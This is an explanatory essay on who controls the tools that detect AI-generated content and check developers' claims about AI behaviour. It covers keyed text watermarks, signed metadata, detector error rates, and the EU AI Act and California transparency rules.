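# Who should control the tools that verify AI-generated content and claims about AI behaviour

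## What verification tools do and what it means to control one

Generative AI systems are programs that produce text, images, audio or video on request. Their developers increasingly mark the output so that software can recognise it later. They also publish claims about how the systems behave, for example that a chatbot refuses to help anyone build a weapon. A verification tool is anything a person can use to check whether content came from an AI system or whether a claim about a system's behaviour is true. Often the developer has the only tool that can check its own claims, and people disagree about whether developers should keep these tools, give them to everyone, or hand them to an independent custodian.

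For content, the question became practical on 2 August 2026, when the European Union's AI Act began requiring providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Independent experts led by Kalina Bontcheva and Anja Bechmann wrote guidance on compliance, the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Signing it is voluntary, according to the European Commission's page of the same name. Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, signed in July and reported around 190 signatories in *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026).

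### Three ways to check content

Signed metadata is the simplest verification tool. Metadata is information stored in a file alongside its content, such as the date of a photograph. When an AI system produces an image, the developer's software can attach a statement of origin and sign it with a private key that only the developer has. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if somebody has altered the statement or the image. The usual format is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity and better known as Content Credentials. Camera manufacturers use it too. But metadata is easily lost. Anthropic's help page, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, lists format conversion, re-saving and screenshots among the causes. Plain text pasted into an email has nowhere to store metadata.

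A watermark is an imperceptible pattern that an AI system places in text, images, audio or video as it generates them. Because the pattern is part of the content, it can survive copying and some editing. Software called a detector can later test content for the watermark, but it needs a secret value, the detection key, to recognise it. Siddarth Srinivasan's *Detecting AI fingerprints* (2024) points out that a developer can therefore build a detector only for its own watermark, so someone with a text of unknown origin may have to try one detector after another.

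Unmarked-content detectors infer AI origin from features of the content rather than from a mark. Outsiders such as the company Pangram can build them without any developer's permission, and they can catch output from developers who mark nothing. For text, the features include habits of phrasing, such as the construction "this isn't X, it's Y" and a fondness for the word "quietly", both mentioned by Anthropic. The detectors' main weakness is accuracy. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes their performance as inconsistent, with poor results on text unlike the training data and possibly more false alarms for non-native speakers. It adds that the differences these detectors rely on may shrink as models improve. In June 2026, the drafters of the Code of Practice, who call this approach forensic detection, judged it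 too immature to meet the Act's requirements and made it optional.

A developer can also keep a record of everything its system produces and search it for a match. The Code permits this only as a supplement to marking, and keeping such a record reduces users' privacy.

### How a keyed text watermark works

Google DeepMind published a text watermark called SynthID-Text in 2024 and uses it in its Gemini chatbot. Claude's watermark is a version of the same method. Both descend from a scheme the computer scientist Scott Aaronson devised at OpenAI in 2022, which OpenAI decided not to deploy, as Aaronson recounts in *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*.

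A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software then draws one at random. In Anthropic's example, the sentence "The weather today was cold and" could well continue with "overcast" or "grey", and chance settles which. The watermark replaces that chance with a choice that looks just as random but depends on a secret key. In the version that Dathathri and colleagues tested, it goes like this:

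1. The software puts the last four tokens and the key through a hash function, which turns any input into a random-looking number and always gives the same number for the same input. This number is the seed.
2. From the seed, the software gives every candidate token a score of 0 or 1. To anyone without the key, the scores look like coin tosses.
3. The software draws candidates using the model's own probabilities, so likely words turn up often and absurd ones hardly ever. It pairs them at random and keeps the higher-scoring token of each pair, tossing a coin for ties.
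4. The winners meet in a second round with fresh scores, then a third, and so on until one token remains. That token goes into the text.

A three-round tournament needs eight candidates. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds, which would need more than a billion candidates per token, but the software can calculate each token's probability of winning directly instead of running the tournament. *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives the formula.

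A single round raises the average score more when the next word is harder to predict. Suppose "overcast" and "grey" each have probability one half. Half the time both candidates are the same word, and the winner's score is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The other half of the time they differ, and the winner scores 0 only if both words scored 0, which happens one time in four. The winner's average score is therefore ½ × ½ + ½ × ¾ = 0.625, against 0.5 for a word chosen without the key. More generally, if two independent draws from the model differ with probability D, one round raises the average to 0.5 + D/4. When the model is nearly certain of the next word, D is close to zero and the round has almost no effect. Anthropic's example is the title of Newton's *Principia*, where only "Mathematica" fits.

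Some seeds favour "overcast" and others favour "grey", but across many seeds the model picks each word as often as it would without the watermark.

Detection repeats the first two steps. At each position in the finished text, the detector recomputes the seed from the key and the four preceding tokens and finds the score of the token that appears there, then it averages the scores. It does not need the user's prompt or the model. Text written without the key should average about 0.5, and marked text should average more.

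### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. Suppose the tournament has one round, so that each token has a single score of 0 or 1, and suppose the scores average 0.5 in unmarked text and 0.55 in marked text. (By the formula above, 0.55 corresponds to a model whose draws differ a fifth of the time.) For a text of n tokens the detector computes

z = (mean − 0.5) × √n / 0.5

which is how many standard deviations the observed average lies above the one expected from coin tosses.

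A typical marked text of 200 tokens has 110 ones, where coin tosses would give about 100. That makes z about 1.4, which is weak evidence of a watermark because unmarked text scores at least that high roughly 8% of the time. A typical marked text of 1,000 tokens has 550 ones against an expected 500, so z is about 3.2, and unmarked text scores that high less than 0.1% of the time. The bias per token is the same in both cases, but it is easier to distinguish from chance in the longer text because there are more tokens to count.

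Somebody still has to decide how high z must be before the detector reports a mark. In this example, a threshold of 2.33 keeps the false positive rate, the share of unmarked content that the detector wrongly reports as marked, at about 1%. The detector would then catch around 80% of marked 1,000-token texts but only about 18% of marked 200-token ones. Lowering the threshold would catch more of the short texts but also flag more unmarked ones.

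The example is simplified. With 30 rounds, each token has 30 scores, so 200 tokens give 6,000 scores, and real detectors do considerably better on short texts than the one in the example. The gain is less than thirtyfold because each round narrows the choice of tokens, so later rounds leave weaker marks. The bias also varies from token to token, and is small in factual passages and in much computer code. The scores are not always independent either, because a repeated phrase produces the same seeds and therefore the same scores, which a naive count would include as new evidence.

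Replacing one token disturbs up to five scores, its own and those of the next four tokens, whose seeds depended on it. Swapping a few synonyms in a long essay leaves most of the signal in place, but replacing every fifth token would in principle erase it.

Detectors also differ in how they combine the scores. If the scores do behave like coin tosses, statistical theory gives the false positive rate of a plain average in advance. But a plain average lets the weak later rounds dilute the strong early ones, according to *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025), so the detector in *TextSeal* (2026) gives the early rounds more weight. *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (2025) found little practical difference between the plain and weighted averages, especially when the model's choices were varied, and left the weighted version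 out of its comparison partly because no exact formula describes how unmarked text scores under it. The open-source release that Hugging Face described in *Introducing SynthID Text* (2024) uses a trained classifier. The only way to learn such a detector's false positive rate is to run it on a lot of unmarked text and count the mistakes. That requires access to the detector, which depends on who controls it.

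### What a result can and cannot show

A positive result from a text watermark is evidence that a system using the key chose many of the words. It is weak evidence of who had the ideas. Anthropic states that its watermark cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited, and that a translation by Claude is marked throughout, even if a person wrote the original, because Claude chose every word. Someone may also have changed the text after the system produced it. The mark does not identify the user or show whether the use of AI was allowed. A positive result can also be wrong, either by chance or through forgery, which means making content appear to carry a mark that its supposed source never placed there.

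Signed metadata give firmer evidence, but only that the holder of a particular signing key attached this statement to this file. They don't show authorship either, since Claude attaches a credential even to files it has only processed.

A negative result is much weaker evidence. The text may be too short or too factual to carry a detectable watermark, or a person may have paraphrased it. It may also come from a model that predates the watermark, or from another developer's system with a different key. A screenshot of a file does not keep the file's metadata. *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency*, published by Monash University's magazine Lens, describes a person who has Claude write a whole piece, changes some words and passes the test. Changing a few words would not always be enough, for the reason given above, but it is still true that no watermark detector can certify that a human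 wrote something.

Some of the overconfidence comes from requiring a detector to answer yes or no. Dathathri and colleagues also tested a detector that gives no verdict when the score is uncertain. This leaves some texts undecided but keeps errors low on the rest.

### How to check a claim about behaviour

A behaviour claim is a developer's statement about what its AI system does, can do or is prevented from doing. Such a claim contains no mark to detect, so the checker has to rely on tests, the developer's internal records and access to the model itself.

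The watermark is a good example, because developers claim that it does not make their systems write worse. Dathathri and colleagues tested this by having people compare marked and unmarked answers to 3,000 questions. The answers came from Gemma 7B-IT, a small Google model that anyone can download, and the raters showed no significant preference on any of five aspects of quality. The researchers published the data, and outsiders can repeat the study. They also ran an experiment that only Google could have run, comparing users' ratings of about 20 million live Gemini responses, some marked and some not. The rate of thumbs-up differed by 0.01% and that of thumbs-down by 0.02%, both within the range of chance.

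Anthropic reports that in its internal testing, marking Claude's text had no effect on quality. To confirm this directly, an outsider would need an unmarked copy of the same model for comparison, and Anthropic marks text from supported models everywhere it offers them. The claim is quite plausible, given how the method works and what Google found, but for Claude itself the public has to rely on Anthropic's account.

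Claims about safety have the same structure. If a developer says its model refuses dangerous requests, a tester can send it some and count the refusals, but learns only about the requests they thought of. Internal records can show whether the developer's own tests had worse results, or whether it tested a different version from the one on sale. Deeper access might let the tester switch off the filters around the model and see what it can do without them. An outside auditor is a person or body outside the developer that uses such non-public information to check claims. Accreditation is formal recognition by an authorised body that an auditor or laboratory is competent and impartial.

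### Control as a set of separate powers

Custody of a detector means holding it or its key, with the power to decide who may use and test it. Control can be divided into at least six powers, so one party need not have all or none of it. Several parties already hold different powers over Claude's text watermark.

| Power | What it covers | Who has it for Claude's text watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Building the tool | Designing the mark and the detector | Google DeepMind published the method; Anthropic made its own version |
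| Holding the key | Keeping the secret and deciding who else gets it | Anthropic |
| Running queries | Submitting content and getting a result | Anthropic, and organisations it admits to a private preview |
| Measuring error rates | Running the detector on content of known origin and counting mistakes | Anthropic, subject to review by regulators |
| Interpreting results | Deciding what a result means in a particular case | Whoever asked, for instance a fact-checker |
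| Publishing results | Telling others about a result or an error rate | Whoever asked, for a single result; Anthropic, for its own test figures |

The fourth and sixth rows follow from the Code of Practice, which Anthropic has signed. Until recognised benchmarks exist, signatories test their detectors against internal ones. They may bring in independent experts, and regulators can request the documentation and access to the detector. Signatories must also let anyone who submits content download a signed record of the result, with a timestamp and a digital fingerprint of the content. A journalist can show this record to a third party, who would otherwise have to trust a screenshot.

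Watermarks in the SynthID-Text family use the same secret key to mark text and to detect the mark, so anyone who holds the key can write text that passes as the developer's. For this reason, Hugging Face told operators who set their own keys to store them privately. Giving outsiders the key therefore gives them much more power than answering their queries does. Signed metadata do not have this problem, since the public key can check a signature but cannot create one. One party can also answer queries about another's content. For example, Google's public detector reads watermarks in output from OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, as Simons reported in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (2026).

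Other powers are also separate, even though they seem to go together. Permission to run queries, for example, doesn't always give an outsider the practical ability to measure errors. A patient outsider may be able to do so by using text from before language models existed as unmarked samples. But to be 95% confident that the false positive rate is below 0.1%, they would need to test about 3,000 unmarked texts without a single false alarm, which would take five months at twenty queries a day. If the detector returns only "found" or "not found", the outsider also can't tell a near miss from a clear negative, or work out how a different threshold would have changed the results.

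Control over verifying claims about AI behaviour is divided in the same way, with access to the model taking the place of the key. One organisation may write a safety test, the developer may run it on a model that only it can access, an outside auditor may read the transcripts, and a contract may determine whether the auditor can publish its findings.

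## Who can check AI-generated content today

As of December 2026, anyone can read the signed metadata in a file, and anyone with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account can check images, video and audio for the watermarks of four companies. Text detection is less open, as Anthropic lets only organisations it has approved use the detector for Claude's watermark. The companies that apply these watermarks, or the supplier of their technology, also run the detectors and measure the detectors' error rates. The European Union and California now require developers to offer detection, but both leave most of the control over it to developers.

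### Watermarks in images, video and audio

SynthID is Google DeepMind's name for a family of watermarks that includes the text watermark described above. The mark is in the pixels of images and video and in the frequencies of audio, so a screenshot or a re-saved copy can still carry it. Google built a website, the SynthID Detector, to find these marks. It first gave access only to testers and, in its 2025 announcement *SynthID Detector*, invited journalists, media professionals and researchers to join a waiting list. Google opened the site to everyone in the first week of October 2026. According to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*, the site recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, the chip maker NVIDIA and the South Korean internet company Kakao, with Apple to follow "soon".

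The site does not accept text, although Google watermarks the text Gemini generates. Users must sign in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account, and a Google representative told Simons that there is no other way to get access.

Google's SynthID Detector gives users one of two results, "watermark detected" or "watermark not detected" (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*). For video and audio, the site also shows which segments contain the watermark. Google deletes the file after returning the result but keeps a short code computed from it for 24 hours. It limits the number of checks per day and forbids bulk checking by software.

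Those limits hardly affect someone checking one suspicious photograph, but they are a serious obstacle to anyone testing the detector itself. The Gemini app's own checker for Google's marks, for example, accepts about ten images, ten videos and ten audio clips in any 24 hours, according to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*. At ten images a day, one person would need 300 days to check the 3,000 unmarked images required to show a false positive rate below 0.1%.

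So the public depends on Google for the error rate. Rijo found no accuracy figures in the site's documentation, where Google says only that false alarms are very rare. The nearest published figure comes from an October 2025 paper in which Google DeepMind researchers tested SynthID-O, a version of the image watermark for outside partners. With the false positive rate set at 0.1%, their detector found 99.72% of watermarked images under the worst alterations they tried, compared with 83.37% for the next best method. That is a very good result, but Google ran the test itself, and the public site may use a different version or threshold.

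Small differences in the false positive rate matter because so many people use the tools. Google told reporters it receives about a million verification requests a day. If half of them were for unmarked files, a rate of 0.1% would produce 500 false alarms a day, and a rate of 0.01% would produce 50.

OpenAI's checking page finds only the SynthID marks that OpenAI's tools add, and Gemini's checker finds only Google's. Google's public site also reads the marks of partner companies. To do this, Google must either hold the partners' detection keys or send queries to detectors that the partners run. Either way, Google decides who may use the site and on what terms, including for content that OpenAI's systems made. If Google tightens its limits, the public can still check that content on OpenAI's page.

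### Claude's text watermark

Anthropic offers its text detector to regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups. It also gives access to some businesses that must check the marks on their own Claude output to comply with the AI Act. Anyone else can register interest, and Anthropic plans to widen access over time.

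A university can apply to use the detector, but a student whose essay the university tests has no obvious category to apply under. Even if the university showed the student the signed record of the result, the student couldn't run the detector on essays they wrote before Claude existed, to see whether their style causes false positives.

A negative result is also hard for an outsider to interpret. Anthropic lists 19 models that support the watermark. For six older ones, the watermark may be unreliable if someone has changed the settings that control how randomly the model picks words, as developers who build on Claude often do. An outsider usually can't tell from a finished text which model wrote it or with what settings.

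Claude attaches Content Credentials to files in formats such as PNG and JPEG, and anyone can use Anthropic's free Claude Content Checker to see whether a file contains a credential that Claude issued.

### Who decides which signed metadata to trust

Content Credentials follow an open standard that lets other software read them, so Anthropic could not easily keep this check to itself. Any such software can use the public key to confirm that the signature is genuine and the file is unchanged, and the result is the same on any computer. The software must also determine whether to accept the name attached to the key.

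The signer's name comes from a certificate in the file, which links the signer to the public key. The software checks whether an organisation on its list of trusted issuers vouches for the certificate, so the result depends on who wrote the list. The list is necessary because anyone can generate a key and make a certificate with the name "Google" on it.

C2PA, the coalition behind the standard, keeps such a trust list. Under a conformance programme it launched in 2025, a company submits evidence that its camera, app or AI system follows the standard and protects its signing keys. If the coalition accepts the product, a certificate authority on the list can issue it a certificate. The coalition's steering committee has included Adobe, the BBC, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony, so organisations that sign content also help decide which signers are trusted.

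Controlling the list of recognised signers gives real power, but less than holding a watermark key. Whoever runs the checking software can use a different list. A news agency, for example, could add its own photographers' certificates. If a signer is missing from the list, the software can still confirm that the file is unchanged since signing, but it will report the signer as unrecognised.

Signature checks also fail in different ways. A valid signature practically never appears by chance, so there is no false positive rate to estimate from thousands of samples. A check can mislead when a thief uses a stolen signing key, an authority issues a certificate to the wrong company, or a genuine signer attaches a false statement. Outsiders would have to investigate the signers to find these failures, and open access to the checking software helps only a little.

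| Tool | Who holds the secret key | Who may query it | Who measures its errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID Detector | Google for its own marks; Google or the partner for partners' marks | Anyone with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account, within daily limits | Google |
| OpenAI's checking page | OpenAI, possibly with Google as its supplier | The public | OpenAI, or Google as its supplier |
| Claude's text detector | Anthropic | Organisations that Anthropic admits | Anthropic |
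| Claude Content Checker | Anthropic holds the signing key, but checking needs no secret | The public | Anyone can repeat the check with other software |

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to mark AI output and make it detectable. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret this to mean that, for every kind of mark, the provider must also make a means of detection available to people who may come across the content, and the result must be readable by humans.

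The Commission prefers a public industry standard that lets any third party build a detector, ideally one that runs on the user's own device. Signed metadata already works roughly like this. Watermarks have no such standard, so a provider may use its own detector or a shared one. The Commission wants this permission to last only until a standard detector emerges that works for every provider, protects privacy and runs locally.

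The Commission sees a developer's sole control of a watermark detector as temporary. For text, that control is unlikely to end soon, because anyone who has the key to detect the watermark can also use it to forge one. Putting a detector on everyone's device would require either a way to hide the key there or a watermark that people can detect without a secret key.

 The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means.

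The Commission exempts source code, very short outputs, corrections of grammar and spelling, and translations from the marking duty. Anthropic marks all text from its supported models, including translations, so its detector may return a positive result for text that the Act didn't require it to mark. Providers also don't have to mark anything they generated before 2 August 2026. Since 2 December the duty has covered systems of any age.

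The European Commission's AI Office supervises systems that a company has built on its own general-purpose model, including Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. National market surveillance authorities supervise most others, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to these authorities. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies.

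### What signatories of the Code must do

A provider can show that it complies by following the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which the European Commission and the AI Board, a body of member states' representatives, have assessed as adequate. As of 18 November 2026, the Commission listed 103 signatories to the part for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The image generator Midjourney and xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, were not on the list. Companies that don't sign have to prove compliance another way. They may have to compare their own measures with the Code's and should expect more requests for information, according to the Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*.

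Signatories can't pick the commitments they like. They sign the whole part for providers, in which "will" introduces a mandatory measure, and "encouraged" and "may" introduce optional ones. The mandatory measures that bear most on who can check content are these:

- Signatories put both signed metadata and a watermark on images, video, audio and formatted documents such as PDFs. Plain text needs only a watermark, and very short text needs none.
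- They provide a free detector for each kind of mark they use, and open it to the general public if the public may encounter the content.
- They let regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational institutions and civil society organisations make as many free queries as they like.
- They delete submitted content immediately after checking it, although they may briefly keep minimal data such as traffic logs for security.
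- They state, where feasible, whether a result rests on metadata, a watermark or something else, and supply a signed copy on request.
- They measure error rates before release and regularly afterwards, on marked and unmarked content, and test how well the marks resist removal and copying.
- They give regulators documentation and access to the detector on a reasoned request.

They must also make their watermark detectors work with other companies' detectors by 2 February 2027. For now, people have to try each system in turn, as the news industry's standards body IPTC (2026) points out.

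Signatories with fewer than a million monthly users may charge a reasonable fee for heavy use of a detector that is expensive to run, but they may not charge the groups with unlimited access.

Under the Code, a signatory can provide its detector as a public specification, downloadable software or an online service. This choice largely determines who controls the detector. Outsiders can run the checks themselves if they have the specification or software, but with an online service the developer keeps the key, sees how people use the detector and can change it without their noticing.

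Unlimited access would let researchers and journalists measure error rates in an afternoon rather than over most of a year. Google's public site has daily limits and bans bulk checks, so Google, which has signed the Code, needs to give these groups access some other way. The Code does encourage limits on the rate of queries as a defence against attacks, so it is debatable how fast they may send an unlimited number of queries. No measure in the Code addresses whether a developer may restrict what researchers publish about its detector.

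#### The exception for text

Plain text is the only type of content read by the public for which the Code lets signatories restrict access to their watermark detectors. Signatories must watermark text longer than 200 tokens, roughly 150 English words, but detection is less reliable at that length than in a long document. For this reason, they may restrict the detector to "verified expert end-users with a legitimate need", which covers the same kinds of organisation as the list above. Anthropic's private preview follows this provision closely.

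The developer must give the experts access, but it also verifies them and decides whether they need it. If Anthropic turned down a local newspaper, the newspaper could complain to the AI Office, which could then examine whether Anthropic had followed the Code.

The restriction must end once more reliable detection of text watermarks has become the state of the art, but the Code sets no date or error rate for deciding when this has happened. Developers are best placed to know how good their detectors are, but a developer that prefers to keep its detector closed has little reason to announce that it is reliable enough to open. According to the Commission's page on the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years. Those reviews are probably the most likely occasion for someone other than a developer to ask whether the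 restriction should end.

The Act itself may not allow the exception. Article 50 requires providers to give the information to the people exposed to the content, and has no separate rule for text. The Commission's positive assessment protects signatories in practice, but a court could still read the Act more strictly.

#### Testing by the developer

The Code requires signatories to test content of varied length, size, subject and type, to avoid data they used to develop the system as far as possible, and to include material without their mark, which may come from other AI systems. They must also test content that has been paraphrased, translated into another language and back, cropped, or printed and scanned.

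The Code is much less demanding about who does the testing. Signatories may invite outside experts to attack the marks, or test under a regulator's supervision, but for now they can do all the testing themselves, against internal benchmarks. The Code asks for low error rates but sets no maximum, and it doesn't require signatories to publish the figures. Two companies could therefore both report a false positive rate of 0.1% after testing on different material, and an outsider would have no way to compare them.

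Regulators can check such figures using their access to the detector, a stronger power than any outside researcher has. How much they achieve with it will depend on whether they have the staff to run their own tests, and there is little evidence yet because the duty is so new.

### California's free verification tool

California's AI Transparency Act took effect in August 2026, at the same time as the European duty. The legislature passed it in 2024 as SB 942, and in 2025 a second bill, AB 853, postponed its start to that date and added duties for online platforms and camera makers. According to a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), the version that took effect required any company whose generative AI system was publicly accessible in California and had more than a million monthly users to offer a free public "AI detection tool"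 for images, video and audio.

That version lasted less than two months. On 30 September 2026 a third bill, SB 1000, removed the million-user threshold with immediate effect, so the Act now covers small providers too. It also replaced the "AI detection tool" with a "disclosure verification tool". The new name is more accurate, because the tool looks for information that the provider embedded and can't recognise AI content in general.

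Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that much of the original duty survives. The tool must be free, accept an upload or a web address, and show any data it finds about the system that made the content. People must be able to use it from other software without visiting the provider's website. SB 1000 now lets a provider rely on a qualifying tool run by a third party, which makes room for shared detectors like Google's. It also lets the provider place reasonable limits on access to prevent malicious use, and the provider will be the first to decide what is reasonable.

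California requires more information in the mark than the EU does. Each image, video or audio file must carry the provider's name, the name and version of the system, the time the file was created or altered, and a unique identifier, either directly or through a link. Most of this is optional under the EU Code.

The Act does not cover text, so a company that offers only a text chatbot has no duty under it to mark the output or provide a detector.

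The state attorney general and other public authorities enforce the Act, and private individuals cannot sue under it. The penalty is $5,000 per violation for each day it continues, so one lasting a year would cost about $1.8 million. For the largest developers, this is far less than the maximum European fine, though separate violations could add up.

From 1 January 2027, large online platforms must look for embedded origin data in the content people post and show users what they find. Most people will then see the result of a platform's check without having to find the right detector themselves. Requirements for makers of cameras and other recording devices take effect in 2028.

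### How the two regimes divide control

The academics who led the drafting of the EU's marking rules call them "aligned" with California's Act in a statement included in *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (Office of Senator Josh Becker, 2026). That is fair for images, video and audio, since both regimes require a mark and a free public way to find it. The table below shows where the regimes differ on each power over a detector. Its California column follows the two law firms' summaries.

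| Power | EU Code, for signatories | California AI Transparency Act |
|---|---|---|
| Building the tool | The developer or a supplier | The developer or a qualifying third party |
| Holding the key | The developer can keep it by offering an online service | The developer can keep it |
| Running queries | The public for images, video and audio; for plain text, possibly only verified experts | The public for images, video and audio, with reasonable limits against misuse; no right for text |
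| Measuring error rates | The developer, with access for regulators and optional outside experts | No specific testing duty; the developer collects users' feedback and acts on it |
| Interpreting results | The user, whom the tool tells what kind of mark it found where feasible | The user, whom the tool shows the embedded data |
| Publishing results | The user can obtain a signed result; the developer need not publish error rates | No duty to supply signed results or publish error rates |

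Both regimes let the public run queries but leave the key with the developer. They differ most over error rates. European regulators can ask for a developer's test results and try the detector themselves. California's nearest equivalent is the duty to collect feedback, but users who receive a wrong result usually have no way of knowing it is wrong.

People in California depend on European rules to check whether text is AI-generated. Anthropic watermarks Claude's output worldwide and gives educational organisations access to its detector because of its commitments under the EU Code. A school in Los Angeles can therefore apply for access, but California's Act doesn't entitle it to access if Anthropic refuses.

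## Three answers to who should hold the tools

The EU and California both let developers keep their detection keys, which developers have reasons to want. Some critics would instead let anyone use the tools, and others would give them to an independent custodian. Hardly anyone gives the same answer for every tool, though. For example, a company might want everyone to be able to read its signed metadata but still keep its text detector closed.

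### Developers should hold them

Anthropic and OpenAI take this position on text watermarks. Google takes the same position on the keys to its SynthID watermarks, although it lets the public use its detector to check images, video and audio.

The best-known argument is that secrecy protects the watermark. *SynthID-Image* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained its image watermark to survive everyday changes such as cropping and compression. Training a watermark to survive every deliberate attack "remains largely unsolved", so the designers settled for resisting attackers with limited information and computing power. That protection depends on limiting what attackers know. With a downloadable detector, an attacker could try one alteration after another until the watermark disappeared. The detector might also help someone forge a watermark, for example to make a defamatory article look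 like a particular company's output.

Developers also know where their tools go wrong. The SynthID team found that logos, pixel art, sparse drawings and black-and-white pictures are hard to watermark well, and that standard image collections rarely include them. An outsider who tested the detector on a standard collection would probably overrate it. OpenAI likewise knew that a tool it built in 2024 to recognise images from its DALL·E 3 model wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of images not made by AI, but 5–10% of images from other companies' AI models. Anyone who didn't know the second figure could easily have attributed a competitor's image to OpenAI.

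#### Weak results and OpenAI's 2024 decision

OpenAI has worried about misleading results for years, partly because of its own experience. In January 2023 it released a free detector for unmarked AI-written text. The tool caught only 26% of the AI-written passages in a deliberately difficult test set, according to *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023). OpenAI withdrew the tool that July because of its low accuracy.

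By 2024 the company had something much better, a text watermark that grew out of Scott Aaronson's work there. Insiders said it was 99.9% effective on long enough texts, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has a highly accurate ChatGPT text detector*. OpenAI held it back anyway. In August 2024 it added an explanation to OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024):

- The mark survived local edits, but people could easily get rid of it by translating the text or having another AI model reword it.
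- Marking text might stigmatise non-native English speakers who use AI as a writing aid.
- The false positive rate was low, but across a very large volume of text even a low rate would produce many false alarms.
- Images, audio and video seemed riskier than text, so OpenAI worked on those first.

An AI detector can harm non-native speakers even when its result is correct, if their teacher or employer treats any use of AI as cheating.

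OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hesitate. In an internal survey, about a third of users said a detector would put them off ChatGPT, and The Decoder thought this was probably why the company held back. OpenAI's published reasons could still be right, but it had to judge the public benefit of a detector when releasing one could lose it customers.

In October 2026, largely compelled by the AI Act, OpenAI changed course and announced textGrain, a watermark for ChatGPT's text in the EU. *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the technology as early and limited. Researchers and expert organisations can apply to use the detector, but OpenAI did not make it public, citing "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives", according to *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026). With the false positive rate set at 1%,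 the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and about 95% of 400-token ones. Changing a quarter of the words reduced detection to 17%.

A layperson might misread such a detector's results. Suppose a school checks 1,000 short psychology answers, 50 of which came from ChatGPT. At 80% detection and a 1% false positive rate, the detector flags 40 of the 50 and nine or ten of the other 950. About one flagged student in five is innocent, far more than "1% false positives" suggests to most people. If the students who used ChatGPT had disguised their answers well enough to cut detection to 17%, the detector would catch eight or nine of them, and more than half of the flagged students would be innocent.

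People also misread correct results. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, labelled users' photographs as AI-made when someone had only retouched them with an AI tool. It changed its labelling policy after users complained (*From Forensics to Ecosystems*, 2026).

#### Confidentiality and responsibility

Someone who wants to check an unpublished manuscript has to send it to whoever runs the detector. If Claude helped write it, Anthropic's systems have probably processed the text already, so using a custodian would give one more organisation a copy. Developers also have secrets to protect, and Srinivasan notes that releasing a detector could reveal proprietary information about the model. The concern is greater for claims about behaviour, because a developer's test records may describe unreleased models or ways around its safeguards.

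Having one party to hold responsible, as the AI Act does with the provider, also has merit. If a custodian ran the detector and it failed, the developer could blame the custodian's software and the custodian could blame the developer's mark. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) warns of a fragmented system in which "nobody is responsible for detection". In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026), Google's head of government affairs for the EU institutions raises a related objection about complexity, that overlapping labels and legal disclosures could confuse the people they are supposed to help.

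The companies mostly defend developer control as right for now. Anthropic says it will widen access to its text detector, and OpenAI describes its case-by-case approvals as a first phase. Their position on claims about AI behaviour is clearer from their practice, which is to run safety tests, publish the results and choose outside "red teams" (testers who try to make a system misbehave) to help with some of the tests.

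### Anyone should be able to check

Supporters of open checking argue that people can't reasonably trust a tool they can't test. The reaction to Claude's watermark in August 2026 is a good example. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) lists users' main complaints. Some said that the watermark made Claude's writing worse, especially its code, or that it secretly identified them. Some said that anyone could remove it, while others said that nobody could. Some users cancelled their subscriptions. A tool that claimed to remove the mark received more than ten thousand stars on the code-sharing site GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

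Nemecek and colleagues attribute this to secrecy. Anthropic's assurances were broadly consistent with published research on the method, but nobody outside the company could test most of them on Claude itself. The exception was the assurance that the watermark adds no hidden characters or extra tokens, which anyone can check by inspecting the text and counting. The results of such checks agreed with Anthropic's account.

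The researchers then showed how much outsiders can learn when a developer publishes its method. Google has released code for SynthID-Text, so they ran it on two models that anyone can download, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each of 500 open-ended questions, they generated one answer with the watermark and one without. To account for normal variation between runs, they also generated a second answer without the watermark, using a different random seed. The watermark changed the measured quality of the prose no more than the new seed did. On programming problems, it lowered the share of correct solutions by about three percentage points on Llama and had no measurable effect on Gemma. Detecting the watermark in code was barely more accurate than guessing.

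So the complaint that watermarking ruins code looks mostly wrong for the method in general. Whether it is wrong for Claude depends on Anthropic's settings, which are secret. Nemecek and colleagues want developers to publish three things:

- matched samples of the deployed model's output, with and without the watermark
- a detector that reports a score, and the score at which it declares a mark
- the settings in use, including whether the software stops marking text that is too predictable and how much output this affects.

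A developer could produce matched samples with very little effort, since it only has to switch the watermark off. The researchers also argue that none of the settings would reveal the key or make the mark easier to remove.

I would not expect this to end the rumours.

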